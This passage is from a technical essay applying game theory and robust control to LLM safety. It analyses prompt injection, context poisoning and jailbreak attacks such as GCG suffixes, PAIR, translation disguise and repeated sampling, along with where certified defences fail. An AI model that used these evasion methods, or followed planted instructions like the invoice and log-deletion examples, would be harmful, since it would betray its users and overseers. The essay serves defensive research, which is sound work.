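where V is the value, L the cost that accrues at each instant and f the law that moves the state. This is the recursion that gave P in the H-infinity example, today's payoff plus tomorrow's value, rewritten for continuous time. At the final moment the value is just the final cost, so the calculation starts there and works towards the present. Theorists reserve the word "differential" for continuous time and call a game in steps a dynamic game.

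For one prompt and one reply, the second term in the bracket disappears because the reply ends the round and the next round starts from an unrelated seed. The defender's weights change between rounds, but each payoff counts only the current exchange, so neither player plans for the change. Writing a reply also takes many steps, since the model produces it word by word, but only the defender moves during those steps.

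### The transcript as the state

A longer interaction comes closer to the control game. The table gives the nearest counterparts.

| Control game | Conversation | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| State | The transcript so far | The transcript plus files, accounts and saved notes |
| Control | The defender's reply | The defender's message or tool call |
| Disturbance | The user's next message | Text from a user, web page, email or tool |
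| Law of motion | New text joins the end of the transcript | The software carries out the call |

A small example with invented payoffs shows what the state adds. An office assistant processes three invoices from one sender and keeps notes between them. The sender can plant half of a malicious instruction in an invoice. One half does nothing alone, but if a second half arrives while the first is in the notes, the assistant pays the wrong account. The assistant notices planted text when it reads an invoice, but cannot find and remove a half once it is in the notes. Both sides see the state.

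| Notes | Invoice | Reply | Score | Notes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Plain | File it | 2 | Unchanged |
| Clean | Rigged | Copy it in full | 2 | Contaminated |
| Clean | Rigged | Write a checked summary | 1 | Clean |
| Contaminated | Rigged | Carry on | −10 | Contaminated |
| Contaminated | Rigged | Stop and ask a human | 0 | Contaminated |

If the run consisted of one invoice, the best reply to a rigged one would be to copy it in full, which earns 2 points instead of 1. With three invoices, the calculation starts from the last. If the notes are clean, the assistant can earn 2 points on that invoice whatever arrives. If the notes are contaminated, the sender sends a rigged invoice and the assistant's best reply is to stop, which earns 0. These are the values with one invoice left, and they are used to calculate the values with two left.

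| Invoices left | Value, clean notes | Value, contaminated notes | Best reply to a rigged invoice when notes are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Copy (2, against 1) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Summarise (1 + 2 = 3, against 2 + 0 = 2) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | Summarise (1 + 3 = 4, against 2 + 0 = 2) |

The best first reply is therefore the summary, even though it is the worse reply in a one-shot game. An assistant that follows the last column, and files plain invoices, earns at least 4 against any three invoices. The proof of this bound adds up one-step inequalities, as the H-infinity proof does. But if the first invoice is rigged and the others are plain, the cautious summary earns 5, while copying earns 6.

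Training on single exchanges would teach the assistant to copy. Because every round starts with clean notes, the assistant would never see contaminated ones and so would not learn to stop. Against three rigged invoices, it could score 2 − 10 − 10 = −18. This may be one reason attacks over several turns were the hardest to stop in the published tests.

### The Red Teaming Game

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to model a whole dialogue as an extensive-form game, a tree in which each player moves after seeing what came before. Its solver keeps a pool of attackers and a pool of defenders and records the payoff of every pairing in a matrix. It finds the equilibrium of that matrix, trains a new attacker and a new defender, each against the other side's equilibrium mixture, adds both to the pools and repeats.

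Progress is measured by exploitability, the total that the players could gain if each switched to its best response. With 3-billion-parameter models and three-turn dialogues, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 after 15 iterations. Late in training against a frozen defender, the attacker succeeded more often in the third turn than in the earlier ones.

The transcript is a state in this game, but unlike Isaacs's approach, the method never computes the value of a half-finished conversation. Each row or column of the matrix is a strategy for the entire dialogue. Methods of this family converge to an equilibrium when every best response is exact. Ma and colleagues find best responses by reinforcement learning, which may be inexact, so the final exploitability of 0.8 may be an underestimate, just as a weak attacker gives too low an ε.

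### Safety filters for conversations

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) uses the Isaacs equation itself. It argues that generative AI should adopt the safety methods that control engineers developed for aircraft and cars, because an action can break no rule and still make harm unavoidable later. For example, a car accelerating towards stopped traffic can make a crash unavoidable before it hits anything. In the paper's chatbot example, a child asks for help preparing food. A reply that recommends putting a bowl in the microwave can lead to harm if the child picks a metal one, so a safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

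In this game, the state is the AI's internal representation of the interaction. The opponent is a virtual user who picks the worst action from those the designer considers possible in that state. The payoff is the closest the interaction comes to a failure, instead of a sum over turns. If the value at the current state is zero or more, some strategy keeps the AI out of failure whatever the virtual user does.

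Bajcsy and Fisac then prove a theorem about a safety filter with three parts. A fallback policy pursues only safety, a monitor predicts whether the fallback could still prevent failure after a proposed reply, and a switch replaces replies that do not pass. If the interaction starts in a state that the monitor rates as safe, no allowed user behaviour can cause a failure, whichever model proposes the replies. The theorem holds for any fallback, so it does not require a solution of the Isaacs equation, but the monitor must predict correctly. A poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned components will limit such systems to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

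Their virtual user also differs from a jailbreaker. It represents uncertainty about what the user will do, and the aim is to avoid harm to that user. A designer may exclude people who knowingly do something dangerous, but a jailbreaker does so on purpose.

The two researchers later supervised an implementation. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as a guardrail that estimates how close to failure a run will come after each possible action. In a simulated driving task presented to the model as text, the guardrail brought the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 39.5% for GPT-5 prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, and 85.2% for a guardrail with direct access to the car's position.

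One comparison in the driving task isolates the value of looking ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to recognise only whether the next action would cause a failure, and paired it with a recovery policy that had succeeded 81.9% of the time when it drove alone. This hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor raised the alarm when recovery was no longer possible.

This guardrail's equation has no opponent, however. It takes the best action for the AI and averages over what the world does next. This is Richard Bellman's equation, the one-player version of Isaacs's, so it gives no bound against hostile text. The monitor also overestimated safety, flagging only 56% of the actions after which the guardrail's own recovery failed, while the filter theorem assumes that it flags them all.

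### A controller for poisoned context

Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026) reintroduce an opponent in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*. They study context poisoning, in which planted text enters a system's memory and influences later answers, as in the invoice example. Their system, GT-MCP, keeps a validated context as the state and treats incoming text as the disturbance. In each turn, GPT-5.3, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 draft separate responses. A controller scores the drafts by how well previously accepted claims support them, how much they agree with one another and how much they would shift the validated context. Only the winning draft may change that context, and if the shift is large, the system returns to an earlier checkpoint.

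As formulated, this is close to the H-infinity game. The controller minimises, and the attacker maximises, the total over all turns of the risk in each response plus the distance between the context and an ideal one. The attacker's own payoff includes a penalty for unusual-looking text. But Jamshidi and colleagues do not solve this min-max problem. Their controller follows a fixed scoring rule with weights tuned on simulated attacks, so it has no value function and no bound.

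GT-MCP was tested on 500 turns, 172 of them under attack. No injection succeeded against the full system. Against a single model, injections succeeded in 17.8% of all turns, or about half of the attacked ones. Majority voting among the three models reduced this to 9.6%, and GT-MCP without its check on shifts in the context reduced it to 4.5%. Every method faced the same schedule of attacks, so the attacks were not chosen to find this controller's worst case.

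The measure of the state is less convincing than the success rates. The researchers define the shift as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69 nats, yet they report a median of 27.63 for the two turns that triggered a rollback and 0 for the rest. 27.63 is the natural logarithm of 10¹², which suggests that they used a different formula that hit a numerical limit. The score apparently worked as an alarm but did not measure how far the context had moved.

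### The case for formal control theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that optimal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier contends that much of the field consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise, and that control theory would supply explicit models of the system, stability analysis and worst-case design. Perrier also divides AI systems into ten layers, from hardware to society, so that researchers can work out how a control at one layer affects the others.

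Two examples show what the formal version would look like. In the first, the state is the model's weights, the control is the training update, and a safety score is a linear function of the weights plus noise. Standard formulas then give the best updates, assuming the designer knows the vector that turns weights into a safety score, which nobody knows for a real model. In the second, two AI systems influence each other's states, and each has its own value function and Isaacs-type equation. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which need not limit harm as a saddle point does because the two objectives need not be opposed.

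Critics contend that language models have too many parameters and behave too irregularly for control theory, and that the calculations would be intractable. Perrier replies that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertain systems, that engineers routinely use approximate solutions over short horizons, and that even a rough model can yield useful bounds. Critics also object that any precise objective invites gaming. Perrier responds that this affects every method based on optimisation, and that min-max designs can allow for it.

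The reply about uncertainty is right about H-infinity control, which tolerated errors in the scalar model. But that calculation started from a nominal model and a limit on its error, and neither is available for conversations.

### State, dynamics and failure

A full transcript qualifies as a state because it contains everything written in the conversation. But a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 1,000 words, and a backward calculation needs a value for each one that can arise. The transcript can also omit relevant information, for example when an attacker spreads a mosaic attack over several conversations.

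For tool calls, a much shorter description of the state can be enough for a proof. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) reduce an agent run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds write access. They estimate from logs, with a margin of error, how each type of call changes these facts. They then work backwards to calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm during the task, assuming the worst permitted call and the worst transition probabilities within that margin. A filter removes calls from the permitted set until this probability is within a chosen limit.

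Here the language model itself is treated as the adversary, so the bound holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for any model behind the filter, including one that has obeyed planted instructions. In a file-system test without the filter, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B carried out a hidden instruction to delete and send out production logs in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. With the filter, a scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5 produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

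The proof assumes that the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the past that affects what a call does next. Baheri and Wei show that if the omitted history can shift the transition probabilities by a total of η, the risk bound for a task of T steps rises by up to Tη/2. In their ten-step task, η = 0.01 could add 0.05, which is their entire risk budget. Their statistical test can show that a list of facts is inadequate, but passing the test doesn't prove that the list is adequate.

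Modelling the dynamics is a separate difficulty. Software responds to a given call in much the same way whoever makes it, so logs help predict its responses. How a person responds to a reply is harder to model. Pandya and colleagues relied on simulators that reliably report whether a run ended safely, but say many agent tasks have none. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes LUCID, which plays the safety game inside a learned model of the world and lets the adversary distort the model's predictions within limits calibrated from data. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to generate possible user responses. A bound from such a simulator covers only the behaviour that the simulator can generate.

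Finally, someone has to define failure. A program can check for a collision, an overdrawn account or a deleted file, but for most harmful text, the definition depends on a judge's opinion. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish situations in which a person's critical needs go unmet from those in which the AI believes this may have happened, and their theorem covers only the AI's beliefs. The theorem can therefore hold even if a microwave catches fire because the AI did not realise that the bowl inside was metal.

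A backward calculation also carries the judge's mistakes into earlier turns. Suppose the judge in the invoice example misses the wrong payment and awards it 2 points instead of −10. With two invoices left, the value is then 4 whether or not the notes are clean. Copying the first rigged invoice now earns 2 + 4 = 6 and summarising it earns 1 + 4 = 5, so copying scores higher even though it lets the attack in.

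## Budgets and prices on the attacker: is there an attenuation bound for text?

The H-infinity guarantee limits cost to γ² times the disturbance energy, plus a term for the starting state. Engineers can use it because they can measure the energy of a gust. A similar guarantee for a chatbot would limit harm to some constant times the size of the attack, which requires a way to measure the size of an attack made of text. Researchers have counted the words or characters that an attacker changes, required the prompt to keep the meaning of a seed request, and measured how improbable the prompt is under a model of a typical attacker.

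### Counting changes to the text

Energy is a useful measure in the scalar system because the disturbance is multiplied by a fixed number, C, when it enters the next state, so doubling the disturbance doubles its effect. The number of words changed in a text has no such fixed relation to the change in meaning. Replacing "put out" with "start" in a question about grease fires changes two words and reverses the request. Translating a harmful request into French changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning, so translation is a good way for an attacker to disguise the request.

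A count of changes also needs a starting point. A gust is measured against calm air, but a prompt has no obvious undisturbed version unless the attacker adds text to a fixed request, as GCG does when it appends a string of characters. The clearest guarantees for text are for attacks of this kind.

Erase-and-check, a defence from 2023, has the simplest proof. It deletes stretches of the prompt, runs a safety filter on every remainder, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a plain request for bomb instructions, and an attacker appends 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). One of the remainders is the original request, so the defence rejects the prompt whatever the 20 tokens are. Like the H-infinity proof, this argument needs no search for the worst case. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six defences that screen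 or alter prompts, gives the certified accuracy as 92% for one filter and 99% for another. Each figure is the share of plain harmful requests that the filter recognises. The drawback is that the defence rejects more harmless prompts, because each one has to pass many checks. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its errors were independent, checking a harmless prompt and 20 shortened versions of it would lead the defence to reject it 19% of the time.

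SmoothLLM, from the same year, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's replies. If 80% of the altered copies defeat an attack, a vote among ten copies defeats it 99.4% of the time. The proof, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out in full, assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever k or more characters of its suffix change. By contrast, the H-infinity proof makes no assumption about the disturbance. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that attacks are rarely k-unstable in practice. The success rates of GCG and PAIR fell exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. But ε comes from measurements, so the new bound covers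 only attacks that behave like those already measured.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead certifies its result against a limited number of edits. A classifier judges random selections of the prompt's meaningful tokens, and the majority vote decides. An attacker who changes a few tokens can affect only the selections that contain at least one of them. If a prompt has 100 such tokens and each selection keeps 10, about 58% of selections will contain none of the 5 tokens an attacker changes. The attacker therefore can't flip the vote if the classifier was right on more than 92% of selections before the change. If each selection keeps 50 tokens, only 3% contain none of the changed ones, and the guarantee disappears. Shorter selections strengthen the guarantee but give the classifier less text to judge.

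This is a worst-case bound, but it is measured in edited tokens, and an attacker who rephrases the whole request edits all 100. *Breaking the Assumptions* argues more generally that attacks that work through meaning fall outside the conditions these certificates require.

### Training on short suffixes

Suffix length can also serve as a budget during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a model can learn to resist suffixes of length M by training on suffixes whose length is proportional to √M.

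Their theorem concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. A one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear parts reads N examples of a linear rule, each an input x with its output y, and predicts y for a new x. The adversary appends M further examples and may shift the x in each by up to a fixed distance. Fu and colleagues train the model on a formula that is always at least as large as the worst-case error, because the worst case itself is too hard to compute. They then prove a limit on the error that includes a term proportional to

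N² × M_test² / M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the lengths in training and in the later attack. For an attack of length 120, the fraction M_test²/M_train⁴ is 23 after training at length 5 and 0.09 after training at length 20. Doubling the training length makes up for quadrupling the attack length.

However, the limit never falls below 2Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the average squared length of an input. A model that ignored its prompt and always predicted zero would have an error of ½Tr(Λ) against any attack. The theorem therefore describes how robustness scales with length, but does not prove that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt. Theorem 1 has a similar gap, since a defender that always refuses satisfies it.

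The experiments are stronger evidence that short suffixes help. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The correlation between GCG's success rate and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 for every model. Training at length 20 cut the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% at every tested length. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours at length 20 and 20.4 hours at length 50.

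The relationship weakened for other attacks. For GCQ, another suffix attack, the correlation was about 0.7 on four models but zero on Llama 3 8B. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before adversarial training, 53% after training on suffixes of length 5, and 55% after training on suffixes of length 50. Training helped against PAIR, but longer suffixes did not help more, so suffix length is a poor measure of attacks that don't use a suffix.

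### Keeping the meaning of the seed

The faithfulness checks in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame restrict the meaning of the attacker's prompts but not their wording. They allow every wording of the same request, which is the set of prompts developers most want to cover.

But faithfulness is a yes-or-no judgment, so it doesn't measure the size of an attack. The plain request and the most elaborate jailbreak built from it both count as faithful, and neither is penalized. A bound would have to hold for every faithful rewording, and nobody can list them all. The judge model that decides which prompts are faithful can also be wrong. The rule is useful in training because it stops the attacker from changing the subject, but it can't be used to calculate how much harm a given attack can do.

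### A price on improbable prompts

KL divergence can measure the size of an attack, and it leads to a bound of the same form as the H-infinity one. An attacker here is a probability distribution over prompts. The reference attacker ρ₀ could be, for example, a language model that receives a harmful request and an instruction to disguise it. For any other attacker ρ, the divergence KL(ρ‖ρ₀) is the average of log[ρ(x)/ρ₀(x)] over prompts x that ρ writes. It is zero when the two attackers are identical and grows as ρ concentrates on prompts that ρ₀ rarely writes.

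Now fix the defender, and let s(x) be the probability that prompt x draws a harmful reply. Choose a price β for each nat of divergence, and define a third attacker that favours the prompts that work:

ρ_β(x) = ρ₀(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the reference attacker's average of exp(s/β). Substituting this into the definition of KL(ρ‖ρ_β) and rearranging gives

average success of ρ = β KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + β log Z − β KL(ρ‖ρ_β).

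A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side:

average success of ρ ≤ β KL(ρ‖ρ₀) + β log Z.

Each part has a counterpart in the control proof. The price β replaces γ², the divergence replaces disturbance energy, and β log Z replaces the starting term Px₀². The dropped term corresponds to 1.31(w + 0.8834x)², which was zero for the worst disturbance and positive for every other. The bound holds for every attacker, including ones nobody has built. The underlying identity is well known, and the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lists it as the duality formula for variational inference.

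Suppose the reference attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time and each prompt either works or fails. The bound holds for every β, and for an attacker one nat away from the reference it is tightest at a β of about 0.177. Then log Z is 0.249, and the bound is 0.177 × 1 + 0.177 × 0.249 = 0.221, or about 22%. The next table repeats the calculation for other divergences and for a defender against which the reference attacker succeeds once in a million attempts.

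| Divergence from the reference (nats) | Highest success if the reference succeeds 0.1% of the time | Highest success if the reference succeeds once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 53% | 26% |
| 6.9 | 100% | 55% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

Each of these figures is attained by some attacker, so no tighter bound is possible from the reference attacker's success rate alone. If the reference succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker that writes only its successful prompts, in their original proportions, succeeds every time and has a divergence of log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. Making the defender a thousand times safer against the reference attacker lowers the bound at one nat only from 22% to 9.5%, as the second column shows.

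Few attackers stay within a few nats of the reference, because divergence adds up over the tokens of a prompt, as energy adds up over time. An attacker that diverges from the reference by an average of 0.07 nats per token reaches 6.9 nats in about 100 tokens.

### The same bound in risk-sensitive control

For some systems, KL divergence and disturbance energy are the same quantity up to a factor of two. Suppose random gusts with a variance of 1 push the scalar system at every step, and an adversary shifts their average by v. The divergence between the shifted and the original gusts is v²/2 nats per step. Putting total cost in place of success, and 2γ² in place of β, turns the bound into

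average cost ≤ γ² × disturbance energy + 2γ² log E[exp(cost / 2γ²)],

where E is the average over the original gusts. The last term is the objective of risk-sensitive control, which Jacobson introduced in 1973. A risk-sensitive controller minimises the average of an exponential, so rare disasters weigh far more than they do in an ordinary average.

Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, used this inequality to explain why such controllers are robust. A designer computes the exponential average for an approximate model. The inequality guarantees that the true system's ordinary cost is at most that average plus the size of the difference between the model and the true system. They also proved a version of the small-gain theorem for noisy systems.

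*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) describes how, for linear systems, the risk-sensitive controller coincides with the saddle-point controller of the game with price γ². In the scalar example at γ = 1.44, both are u = 5.4957x. The paper's formula for the risk-sensitive cost gives 0.95 per step, so with random gusts plus a steady push of size v, the average cost per step is at most 2.07v² + 0.95. For v = 1, the bound is 3.0 and the actual cost is 1.9.

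The argument also extends to conversations in principle. Divergence adds up over turns, and *Dynamic Programming* shows that planning against an adversary who pays a KL price is the same as risk-sensitive planning. A developer could therefore work backwards, as in the invoice example, and give each state the value

F(state) = β log E[exp((harm this turn + F(next state)) / β)],

where E averages over what a reference user would write next. Expected total harm would then be at most β times the total divergence plus F at the start. The calculation avoids a search for the worst user, but still requires a value for every transcript and a model of the reference user.

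### What AdvGame's penalty does

AdvGame penalizes its attacker in this way for diverging from its starting model, with β = 0.1. The highest expected reward minus this penalty that any attacker can reach is β log E[exp(R/β)], where R is the attacker's reward and E averages over the starting model's prompts. This is the second term of the bound, with reward in place of success.

Paulus and colleagues use the penalty to keep the attacker's prompts readable, which leaves a smaller space to search and makes training more tractable. They do not use it to derive a bound. The penalty is also weak at β = 0.1. If a successful prompt earned 1, a failed one earned 0, and the reference succeeded 0.1% of the time, the best attacker would succeed 95.7% of the time. It would diverge from the reference by 6.4 nats and lose only 0.64 to the penalty. The bound on its success rate would be 0.31 plus 0.1 per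 nat of divergence, which allows 100% at 6.9 nats. AdvGame's actual rewards come from comparisons and have no fixed scale, so these figures only illustrate how weak the restraint can be.

The trained attacker does not measure the bound either. It may fall short of the best possible attacker, and its penalised reward would then underestimate β log Z, whereas a guarantee needs an overestimate. A developer could instead sample prompts from the reference attacker and estimate Z directly. This is easier than finding the worst prompt, because Z is only an average, but rare successes dominate it. At β = 0.1, a successful prompt counts 22,000 times as much as a failed one. To guarantee that an attacker with a budget of one nat succeeds at most 5% of the time, the reference attacker would have to succeed less than four times in 100 billion attempts. A developer would need about 77 billion attempts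 without a success to be 95% confident of that, and would have to start again after every update to the defender.

### Attackers without a budget

The γ² penalty on a disturbance's energy in the H-infinity game is a device for proving a bound. It doesn't constrain real wind, just as a penalty on divergence doesn't constrain jailbreakers. The bound is useful because winds have limited energy and engineers know roughly how much to expect. Nobody has a comparable limit on how far a jailbreaker's prompts will diverge from those of a reference model.

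An attacker who can test prompts can diverge from the reference with little effort. Suppose the attacker draws up to 1,000 prompts from the reference, tries each on the defender, and keeps the first that works. If the reference success rate is 0.1%, the attacker finds a working prompt 63% of the time. The divergence is only 3.7 nats, so the bound holds, but the attacker just had to repeat an easy query. PAIR and TAP also make repeated attempts, and they improve the prompt between attempts.

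If a person always sends the same jailbreak, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference would write exactly that text. Even with a reference that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the divergence for a given 20-token GCG suffix would be 230 nats, over thirty times the amount at which the bound reaches 100%. This fits AdvGame's results on both Llama and Qwen. Against the Llama defender, GCG succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 9.1% for PAIR and 12.8% for TAP.

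Dupuis and colleagues found the same limit in control. Their bound is meaningful only when the divergence between the design model and the true system is finite. In the continuous-time systems they study, even a small error in the assumed strength of the noise makes the divergence infinite. They therefore broaden the design model to include the errors that worry the designer. A developer could likewise build a reference attacker that copies GCG 1% of the time, which would limit GCG's divergence from the reference to at most log 100 = 4.6 nats. However, this would raise the reference attacker's own success rate, and the developer would have to know about GCG beforehand. An attack not yet invented could still have a large divergence from the reference.

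### Reweighting known attacks

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, a training method that uses the KL bound explicitly. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss over a set of attacks, whereas WARDEN minimises the worst average loss an adversary could produce by reweighting that set while keeping the new weights within a chosen divergence of the original ones. By the duality formula, this worst case becomes the logarithm of an average of exponentials.

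Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature that the method adjusts during training. Suppose four attacks have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The hardest attack gets 33% of the weight at τ = 5 and 71% at τ = 1, compared with 25% under equal weighting. The divergence limit caps this share at about 46% when set to 0.1 nats, the value that worked best in the researchers' tests.

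WARDEN helped most when the underlying training method had left a model vulnerable. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr-7B it fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model also answered fewer simple harmless questions, down from 97.5% to 47.5%. These tests used 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a success rate by 2.5 points when each is tried once.

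The mathematics is exact, but the adversary can only reweight the training examples. Putting any weight on a prompt outside that set makes the divergence infinite, so the worst case excludes such prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues state that emphasising hard known examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Another limitation is that the method bounds the training loss, which is only a stand-in for harm.

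### Keeping and losing the guarantee in robotics

Measuring the disturbance well is not enough to preserve the guarantee. Robotics researchers can measure the force on a machine, yet Lee and Lee call the link between their cost-to-disturbance ratio and H-infinity control only "motivational".

The method takes the logarithm of the ratio of cost to squared force, so the adversary gains from a stronger push only if cost grows proportionally faster than squared force. This has the same effect as charging the adversary a price on squared force equal to the ratio it currently achieves. An H-infinity designer fixes this price beforehand, but here it changes with the adversary's ratio, so there is no fixed attenuation level to check.

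The ratio that one trained adversary achieves can also be far below the controller's true level. In the scalar system, the controller u = 4.60x has a true squared attenuation level of 3.64, which the ratio approaches under a long steady push. An adversary that had learned to alternate between pushing left and right would achieve only 0.19.

The method can still produce good controllers. On a simulated double pendulum under a constant sideways force of 4, its average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for Pinto and colleagues' method. The pendulum fell in 8% of runs, compared with at least 54% for every other method in the main comparison. At a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5, it fell in 78% of runs. On the easier single pendulum at the same force, Pinto and colleagues' method had the lower cost. Lee and Lee did not choose any of these forces to find the controller's worst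 case.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) stays closer to the H-infinity proof. Its theorem requires a function F of the state, like Px² in the scalar example. Suppose that, on average over the states the controller visits, F rises at each step by no more than half the difference between λ² times the size of the disturbance and the size of the error signal. Then λ limits the ratio of error to disturbance. The F terms cancel when the steps are summed, as in the H-infinity proof.

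Training satisfies this condition only approximately. Zhai and colleagues represent F with a neural network and penalise both players when sampled steps violate the inequality. The penalty makes violations less common but does not rule them out, and the samples do not cover every state. The theorem also requires F to be at least zero, whereas the network learns to predict an advantage, an estimate of how much better a move is than average, which can be negative. The theorem therefore does not guarantee its bound for the trained controllers. They still coped better with changed masses than controllers trained with Pinto and colleagues' method, succeeding in 38.4% of trials instead of 20.4% on a simulated hopping robot, with smaller gains on three other tasks.

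Learning can preserve the guarantee when the system is linear. Zhang, Hu and Başar studied three policy-gradient methods, which improve a controller in small steps, for linear systems with an H-infinity limit. The cost can stay finite up to the boundary of that limit, so lowering the cost does not by itself keep a controller within it. Two of the methods nevertheless take steps that keep every controller within the limit, without explicit correction, and converge to the best such controller. Risk-sensitive control of linear systems is a special case of their result, so training also preserves the KL bound for those systems.

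## Training against perturbed activations

Limiting the size of an attack requires a way to measure it, and text has no natural measure of size. But inside a language model, a prompt becomes a set of vectors, and a vector has a length. Several research groups therefore let the adversary change these vectors directly instead of writing a prompt, and limit the size of the change. The adversary then acts much like wind on an aircraft, moving the system's state a measurable distance. But chatbot users can only send text, so this training helps against them only if resistance to these changes carries over to prompts.

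### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, turns each token of the prompt into a vector. In Meta's Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the vectors pass through 32 layers. For each position, a layer uses the vectors at that position and earlier ones to compute a correction, which it adds to the position's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer the activations, or latent state. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

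Latent adversarial training puts an adversary inside this process. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the game as

min over θ of Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Here f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, g is the rest, x is a prompt, y is the desired reply, and θ is the weights. L is a loss that falls as the desired reply becomes more probable. The adversary adds a vector δ of length at most ε to the activations. Madry's formula for images has the same form, except that the adversary changes the input instead of the activations.

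### The inner search

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the adversary a specific goal. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The adversary tries to make the model produce the harmful answer by perturbing its activations at four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2 7B), with a separate limit on the perturbation's length at each layer.

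1. The training program runs the model on the request and measures the probability of the harmful answer and of the refusal.
2. It freezes the weights and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most favour the harmful answer over the refusal. It considers only the positions of the request, not those of the reply.
3. It moves the perturbation a step in that direction.
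4. If the perturbation at any layer has become longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε. With ε = 1, for example, a perturbation of (0.9, 1.2) has length 1.5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
5. After several repetitions, the program holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights so that the model refuses in spite of it.

Training on these rounds alone could teach the model to refuse everything. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore either also train on ordinary conversations or penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour on them.

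Activations suit this kind of search because they vary continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly to a stronger attack. Tokens are discrete, so a program such as GCG has to try many substitutions to find a good one. Compared with ordinary refusal training, R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG suffixes, needed about 6,600 times as many passes through the network, and Sheshadri and colleagues' method, which perturbs activations, needed nine times as many.

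### Four kinds of perturbation

Casper and colleagues use an untargeted adversary, which tries to make the desired reply improbable without aiming for a particular replacement. The payoffs are exactly opposed, as in the H-infinity game. But the adversary can win by scrambling the activations until the model produces nonsense, the same problem Paulus and colleagues saw in opposed payoffs for prompts. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues also keep each perturbed activation within the range found naturally in the same batch.

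Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary tries to elicit a chosen harmful answer, so it gains nothing by making the model produce nonsense. In their comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The drawback of targeting is that the two players' payoffs are no longer exactly opposed, because a model that resists every push towards the chosen answer may still fail in some other way.

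Embedding-space training uses a latent attack that perturbs only the token vectors, before the first layer. Sheshadri and colleagues combine this attack with perturbations at later layers.

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) replaces the adversary's search for a perturbation with a fixed operation. The paper reports that different jailbreaks work by removing the activations' component along a single refusal direction, and its method trains the model to behave safely with that component removed. If the activations are (3, 4) and the refusal direction is the first axis, removal leaves (0, 4). The size of this change, 3, depends on the activations, so the perturbation has no fixed size limit. The training covers other attacks to the extent that they share this mechanism. The evidence that they do is mixed, since detectors trained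 on some kinds of jailbreak often miss others.

### Results against real attacks

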